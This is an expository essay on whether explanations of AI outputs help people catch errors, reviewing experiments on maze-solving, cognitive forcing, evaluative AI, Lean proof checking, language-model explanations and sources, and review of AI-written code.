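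Higher stakes may also change what people want explained. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude et al. (2024) interviewed people who had to decide whether to adopt two AI systems. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind using the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. An investor might likewise care more about whether the bank earns a commission on a recommended fund than about which inputs led to the recommendation. No explanation of the model's calculations would reveal the commission. The explanations in the interviews also made people more confident, though they still had trouble understanding the systems and judging how well they understood them.

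## When an explanation lets the user check the output

If a website tells a jobseeker that it recommends warehouse work because of her old profile, she can tell at once that the reason is out of date, since she knows her own qualifications. Most of the explanations in the experiments on decision support and images gave people nothing they could check so easily. Fok and Weld think this is why those explanations so rarely helped. In their theory, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user check whether a particular output is correct. They admit that the theory "may appear self-evident", but most research has aimed instead to reveal how the model reached its output.

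### A path through a maze and highlights in a review

Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and an AI answers yes. Without an explanation, she can either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right and she has saved herself the search; otherwise, she can still solve the maze herself. She can therefore benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than she is.

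Fok and Weld compare this with computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring may grow exponentially with the network's size, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

Their contrasting example is a film review that first praises the special effects, then criticizes the characters, and finally calls the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly which words influenced the AI, but the label is still wrong. To find that out, the user has to read the rest of the review, as she would have done without the AI.

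Highlighting can be nearly useless for some tasks and conclusive for others. For example, if a user asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm, that sentence confirms the answer.

Under this theory, faithfulness also matters less for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and then find a sound argument for it. The argument doesn't describe how they got there, but others can still check it. A list of all the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, yet nobody could use it to check an output. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

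An explanation that cannot confirm a right answer may still expose a wrong one. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions overall:

- **Plausible but wrong:** the AI often makes a mistake for a reason that sounds sensible, as with the film review, so the explanation doesn't give the mistake away.
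- **Right for the wrong reason:** the patient may have lung cancer even though the AI looked at the wrong part of the scan. A radiologist who rejects the diagnosis because of the explanation then makes a mistake. One who avoids that mistake still has to diagnose the patient from scratch, so the AI has saved no time.

Users cannot verify some outputs at the time they have to act on them. A loan officer can check the income in an applicant's file, but she cannot tell from the file whether the applicant will lose their job next year. If a model predicts that the applicant will default, an explanation can at most help her verify the facts behind the prediction.

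### The table of 29 tasks

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. For each task, they recorded whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people using the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | No complementary performance | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
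| No | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The five successes are a maze task, two sets of factual questions, and two sets of multiple-choice questions for which people could interact with the AI. In the three unclear cases, people with explanations outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Two of these cases come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

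If someone had given the five "yes" labels to tasks at random, the chance of matching all five successes would have been 1 in 118,755, so luck is not a serious worry. The labelling is a serious worry because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves, to experiments whose results were already known, and they give no procedure for doing so. Once an experiment has succeeded, it is easy to think of a way its explanations helped people check the answers, so the pattern could be partly circular.

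This risk is small for most tasks in the table. In 21 of them, the explanation was some form of feature importance, saliency map or example, and all 21 are labelled "no". Anyone who accepts the argument about the film review could have predicted those labels without knowing the results.

The risk is greater for the seven tasks with written reasons, because four are labelled as allowing verification and three are not. Reasons for quiz answers have this label, for example, but arguments about law-school admission questions do not. This distinction is defensible, since a quiz player may recognise a fact immediately, while checking a logical argument can take as long as answering the question. But a sceptic could reply that people in both experiments read reasons and judged whether they were convincing. The labels would be more persuasive if people who did not know the results had assigned them.

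A later experiment fits the theory if its explanations did not let people verify the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested feature importance, examples and a combination of the two on 274 people. None of these improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them followed wrong advice more often.

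### The maze experiments

A better way to avoid circular labels is to keep the task the same and vary how easily people can check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze that measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

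The researchers used a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people working alone achieved in pilot studies. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, its route went through a wall. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | The AI's answer alone, or with a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
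| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | A highlighted route, or directions in words ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was higher with directions in words, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 of them from studies 1 and 2 | Five ways of presenting the answer in hard mazes | Overreliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct hard maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance, and so did a highlighted route |
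| 5 | 76 | The difficulty of the maze, or the form of the explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and for routes over words |

Because some people's results count in more than one study, the total is 731 participants.

Study 2 is the most direct test of the theory. The written directions described the same route as the highlighted line, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. People given written directions overrelied about as much as people given no explanation. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is weaker because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later instead of assigning people at random.

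The zero in study 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 15 people saw the blue routes and each saw only three wrong answers. The change of colour also pointed out the error for them. A real AI that could detect when its route crossed a wall would presumably look for another route instead of marking the error.

In study 5, people could solve a maze with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits, worth up to 10 cents, or accept fewer credits to get an explanation as well. They valued a highlighted route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they valued it about 19 credits more than directions in words.

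The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they don't fully support the maze's place in Fok and Weld's table. In hard mazes, people were more accurate with the highlighted route than with the AI's answer alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not compare this accuracy with that of people alone or the AI alone, a comparison needed to show complementary performance. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlights in image and text tasks give incomplete information about the model, so the results may not carry over to those tasks.

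### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues regard overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In its simplest form, a check pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss from following a wrong output, and *c* is the cost of the check. This is the rule for reading explanations of recommendations, with the chance of a better choice split into *e* and *d*.

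Suppose the loan officer has a tool that works out an applicant's income from a year of bank statements. The tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check catches 90 per cent of the errors, and each error she misses adds 50 minutes of work. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 minutes, before subtracting the time the check takes. The check takes 12 minutes if she has to add up the statements herself, but only 3 minutes if the tool marks the payments it counted.

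| The tool's error rate | Benefit of a check | Result of a 12-minute check | Result of a 3-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 minutes | Loses 3 minutes | Saves 6 minutes |
| 1% | 27 seconds | Loses about 11½ minutes | Loses about 2½ minutes |

On these assumptions, the 12-minute check is worth doing only if the tool is wrong more than 27 per cent of the time, and the 3-minute check only if it is wrong more than 7 per cent of the time. Between those two error rates, she should therefore check only if the payments are marked. Above 27 per cent, she should check either way, though the marks still save her nine minutes. Below 7 per cent, she should accept the figure either way.

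The rule accounts for most of the maze results. Easy mazes take little effort to check even without a highlighted route, while hard ones take a lot unless the AI highlights its route. Written directions don't reduce the effort enough. The medium mazes fit the rule less well. Without an explanation, people overrelied more in medium mazes than in easy ones, which suggests that checking took more effort, yet highlighting the route made no clear difference.

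This simple version of the rule leaves out what happens after the check. If the officer finds an error with the 3-minute check and then needs 12 minutes to work out the right figure, she saves 38 minutes instead of 50. The average benefit falls from 9 minutes to about 7. She may also reject a correct figure because the marked payments look odd, as the radiologist might reject a correct diagnosis. Such false alarms would reduce the benefit further.

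An officer who skips the 12-minute check will follow a wrong figure in one case out of five. Researchers who judged her by outcomes would count each of those cases as overreliance, even though skipping the check saves her time on average.

### Difficulty, expertise and stakes

An explanation can save more work on a harder task, but it can also be harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why explanations didn't reduce overreliance in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The reviews may have been easy enough to judge without help, while the arguments about admission questions were too complicated to check quickly. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

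Expertise affects both how long a check takes and how likely it is to catch an error. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but to judge an explanation of a prostate scan, a user has to know where the prostate is and that a dark area may be a tumour. If a new loan officer caught only 30 per cent of the income tool's errors, each check would save her an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 3 minutes, so even the quick check would save no more time than it takes.

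Higher stakes can justify checking a very accurate system. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the 3-minute check is worthwhile if an error is worse than losing about five and a half hours of work. Failing to treat a tumour is much worse than that, so a doctor may have good reason to check an AI that is almost always right.

People are more likely to make such a check if they bear some of the loss. If an applicant loses a house because of a wrong income figure but the officer loses nothing, the rule gives her no selfish reason to look for errors. The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiment gave people more reason to be accurate, and they overrelied less. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to decisions with serious consequences, partly because people react differently to losses and gains.

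### Making people think first

Some designs keep the explanation unchanged but try to make people pay more attention to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In the rest, it missed the ingredient and suggested replacing another, so people could catch the error by looking at the photograph.

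Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. The researchers made others think first in one of three ways. They had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to replace:

| Meals | No AI | Explained suggestion shown immediately | Explained suggestion with a design that made people think first |
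|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Only those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Across all meals, the designs made no significant difference. The figures imply that when the AI was right, the share of right answers fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled out most of the gain. In terms of the cost rule, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the designs increased the effort of relying on the AI without thinking. The designs did not make checking easier.

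People rated the thinking designs as more complex. On average, they also rated them slightly lower, but not significantly, on trust and on wanting to use the system. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might well pick one that encourages overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people improved from 2 to 11 per cent at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, while others showed no significant improvement. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient to replace, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent.

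Professionals may respond to these designs differently from crowd workers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who made their own decision first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. For these radiologists, a design meant to reduce overreliance could cause underreliance.

### Evidence for several answers

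An explanation usually argues for the AI's preferred answer, even when people have to wait to see it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares this to a friend who always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. He proposes evaluative AI, which doesn't necessarily recommend anything. It resembles a friend who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it.

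Miller illustrates this with a system for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor choose which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence in favour. The lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against the diagnosis. The doctor can then ask for the evidence on melanoma.

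The maze theory suggests why this could help. Suppose an AI is asked which of three exits is closest to the start, and it draws a route to the one it recommends. The user can check that the route is valid, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that people would achieve complementary performance if they saw the shortest route to each exit. A person choosing between diagnoses is in a similar position, because strong evidence for one doesn't rule out even stronger evidence for another.

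Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking lay people whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, their system calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(feature, if the answer is right) / P(feature, if the answer is wrong)].

If 60 per cent of high-priced houses have a feature and only 20 per cent of the others do, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so the feature supports "high". A feature with a negative weight counts against the answer.

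One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the prediction. The third group made better decisions than either of the others. It overrelied less than the first group but underrelied slightly more. It also underrelied less than the second group, so the benefit did not come just from hiding the prediction.

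People who saw all the evidence could have worked out the hidden prediction by adding up the weights, since the AI would pick the price with the highest total when all three were equally likely to begin with. The design made them compare the three prices instead of deciding whether to accept the one the AI had picked.

Comparing options takes effort, and Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Diagnosing an unusual lesion fits that description better than processing forty loan files in an afternoon.

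### Verification without understanding

In mathematics, people can verify an AI's output without understanding it. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe a small trusted core, or kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. As with the maze, finding a proof may be extremely hard, but the kernel only has to confirm that each step is valid.

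In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen describes how it feels to receive such a proof. In 2016, he proved that when players share entangled quantum particles, their chance of winning many copies of a game at once shrinks as the number of copies grows. He could not prove that this chance shrinks exponentially, but an OpenAI model did.

Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had a version in Lean, but wrote that this "doesn't give me any understanding". He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. Asking ChatGPT questions for an hour did not help much. A researcher looking for the next theorem needs that understanding, even if someone who only wants to use this one doesn't.

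People still have to understand what the computer has checked. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, though it would reject any attempted proof.

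A valid proof of a different statement is a more serious problem for users, because Lean will accept it. According to the Xena Project, in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might wrongly assume that the computer had checked the whole result.

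The post therefore recommends asking four questions. The first two are whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper and whether the code compiles. The other two, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them, are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics.

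A paper's written proof can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof establishes the theorem it states but doesn't confirm the written argument. A mathematician who reads the written version to learn why the theorem is true may therefore get an unfaithful explanation of the proof that Lean accepted.

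AI is making these checks much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a paper's proofs into Lean step by step. Wang tested the agents on the original versions of three published statistics papers that the journals or authors later corrected. In all three, the agents found the known error at the step identified in the correction.

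Reading the statement can still take a lot of human work. The AI company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure exactly what it proves.

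## Answers and finished work from language models

Nearly all the answers that people get from language models come with an explanation, whether or not the user asked for one, but few come with anything a computer can check. The bank's loan model outputs only a figure, 23 per cent, whereas a language model asked about the same application will give its view and several sentences of reasons. It can do the same for a rash or a broken spreadsheet.

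Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that this habit comes from training models on people's preferences, since people tend to prefer longer answers. They point out that such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. When they asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, it gave a fluent explanation for all 12 of their questions.

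Language models' answers can come with four kinds of supporting material, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the loan officer asks a language model whether the bank's lending policy lets her count an applicant's overtime pay as income:

- A reasoning trace is what the model writes on the way to its answer: "Section 4 excludes bonuses. Is overtime a bonus? Section 6 allows it after a year."
- A summary of the trace is shorter and tidier: "Compared the rules on bonuses and overtime."
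- An explanation written afterwards argues for an answer that already exists: "Yes, because the applicant has worked regular overtime for more than a year."
- A cited source is a document she can open, such as the policy itself.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the full traces (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). A trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may leave out something that mattered, as most of the traces in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues left out religion, and a summary can leave out more. A cited source only has to be genuine and support the answer, and doesn't have to reflect how the model works.

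### Explanations and sources for factual questions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. Explanations, sources and contradictions in ChatGPT's answers seemed to influence people, so the researchers tested all three on 308 adults in the United States.

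Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an answer from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta, and the last column averages the results for right and wrong answers:

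| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the top row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The wrong answers to these questions seemed more plausible to most people. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

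Whether sources do more for accuracy than explanations depends on how often the model is right. If its accuracy is *a* and people behave as they did in the experiment, the gains over showing the answer alone are, in percentage points:

- explanation: 11.0*a* − 4.6(1 − *a*)
- sources: 6.2*a* + 10.0(1 − *a*)

Explanations and sources improve people's accuracy equally when the model is right about 75 per cent of the time. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would add 9.4 points and sources 6.6. But people who saw explanations would still be right only 72 per cent of the time, well below the 90 per cent they would reach by copying the model.

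Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still gave the wrong answer even though the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant. Links also made people more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong, and some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. A model that cited irrelevant pages might therefore gain much of the same credibility.

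Contradictions seem to have made some people more cautious. Theta's explanation for the Brazil question began with "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at just under half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

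### How sure people are that an answer is right

Users normally don't see the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared these probabilities with estimates by 301 people, who read the models' explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

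The comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one and checks which got the higher estimate. Guessing would favour the right answer in 50 per cent of pairs. The models' own probabilities favoured it in 75 to 78 per cent, but the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations favoured it in only 59 to 60 per cent. On the usual statistical assumptions, the people's result corresponds to a *d′* of a little over 0.3, about the same as in the used-car experiment. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

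Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People favoured the right answer in 54 per cent of pairs when given explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words, and in 57 per cent when given only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A", a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability. People were better at judging those answers, but on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices did not improve.

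### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve themselves, so that they would have to depend on the explanation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that shows users its full reasoning trace. Four of the eight answers each participant saw were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

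The researchers divided participants at random into five groups of 25. False trust, in the last column, is the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
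| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In the table of Palod and colleagues' results, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers. Measured by *d′*, people told right answers from wrong ones slightly better with traces (0.57) than with arguments for and against (0.54), and much better with either than with the answer alone (0.16). The results for traces don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

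Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, yet by their own definition false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned participants to groups at random, so the other four groups should have known just as little.

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. This would matter most where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

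All these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gap between 53.8 and 60.4 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points even if the judgements are all independent. The main text gives no significance tests.

Participants also said that 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. But the one-sided arguments could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after seeing those answers.

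Traces that people found unhelpful may still have helped them judge the answers. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of the answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. Perhaps R1's traces were more muddled when its answers were wrong, and readers noticed. If so, a summary that tidied up a muddled trace would remove a sign that the answer might be wrong.

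### Finding the mistake in a trace

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. They took reasoning by GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable, and inserted a single kind of error into some of it. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

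| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| An important step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and they were also the most common when Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning from six models. This makes it harder to tell from a trace whether a model has discriminated, because a trace that leaves out religion may contain nothing that looks wrong.

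Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Trust was mostly related to agreement, as people who shared the model's verdict trusted it more and reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a particularly hard case because readers bring their own opinions and can't look up the answer. But they asked every participant whether there was an error, and few people are prompted to consider that when they read a chatbot's reasoning at home.

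### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not increase overreliance in a fact-checking experiment. They asked 208 people to assess verdicts from Qwen2.5, an open model, on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each one, participants chose whether to use it or "do more research".

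All participants saw the model's certainty level and could open the two documents used for its verdict without leaving the page. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's uncertainty.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
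| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could have been due to chance. Across all three groups, *d′* was about 1.0, far higher than in the experiments on factual questions or science problems. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

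Most of Theta's users, by contrast, ignored its links. The most likely reason is that checking a link is less often worth the effort. Opening a box on the same page takes a second, while following a link means leaving the task and searching a long web page for the relevant sentence.

The experiment can't prove that the documents prevented overreliance, because every group had them. Participants could also turn down a verdict easily, since those who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any. The researchers first asked test users whether each claim was true or false, but changed the question because those users concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

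Explanations did make people read less of the evidence. That saves time when the explanation is a fair summary of the documents, but it also makes readers less likely to notice when it isn't. The documents can also mislead. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### What users question in real conversations

In real conversations, language models appeal to authority far more often than they give web addresses. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, most of them with ChatGPT, from two public collections that run to 2025. They used a language model to classify what the user did next. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9 per cent appealed to research, experts or some other authority,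 and 1.33 per cent contained a written-out web address.

The real gap is probably smaller. The word patterns that Biswas and Lin used to detect appeals to authority were right only about two thirds of the time, and correcting for this would reduce the 31.9 per cent to about 21. The collections are also missing some links that users could see. Perplexity is an AI search engine, and about 40 per cent of its answers that seemed to cite a source have no source in the released data.

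Users questioned 28.7 per cent of the checkable answers, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them. They carried on after the rest, though some may have checked elsewhere. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common when the user had started by asking for technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

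Asking a model whether it is sure is a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim and may just be another fluent explanation. The records don't show whether users' doubts were justified. They also don't settle whether seeing a reasoning trace makes people more critical, since traces were associated more with objections than with requests for support in one collection, and the reverse was true in the other.

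### Work too long to read

Users can easily read a one-paragraph answer in full, but language models now also produce finished work, such as computer programs, that few users read from beginning to end. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0 per cent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Of all respondents, 99.1 per cent had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

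Companies have traditionally had a second programmer review each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this process at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes. The monthly number of changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

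| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company was therefore relying on a growing amount of code that none of the author's colleagues had examined. So far, there are no obvious signs of trouble. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers also undo a change only after someone notices a problem.

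The decline in review may not be general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, throughout the period studied, people in open-source AI projects reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The median review rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

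### Explanations, tests or sources

Suppose the bank has a language model write a program that works out applicants' incomes from their bank statements. The manager who has to approve it can't read code. She could still use a source, an explanation or a test, but for different purposes.

A source can settle what the program is supposed to do. The bank's lending policy, for example, may specify whether a tax refund counts as income.

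An explanation can reveal what the model assumed. If the manager reads that the program adds up every payment into the account, she can see that refunds and transfers from savings will inflate the total. But the explanation may not match the code, and she can't tell whether it does by reading the explanation.

A test checks what the program actually does. The manager can run it on past applicants whose incomes her staff have already worked out by hand. If the program were wrong about 5 per cent of applicants, the chance that it would get 60 randomly chosen ones right is

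0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

Sixty correct results would be good evidence that the code's error rate is below 5 per cent, without anyone having to read the code. They would provide little evidence about how it handles unusual applicants, such as people paid in a foreign currency, if there were none among the 60.

The manager's staff would have worked out the right answers independently. Many developers instead ask a language model to write the tests too, and somebody must then judge whether the tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to make this judgment. An assertion is a condition that a program's result must meet. In one example, a program must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI-written assertion compares only numbers with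 different values, so it ignores two identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be, and would reject a correct program.

Participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident about both. Adding an explanation in plain English did not help overall. Poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did, and led to less accurate judgements than good explanations. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

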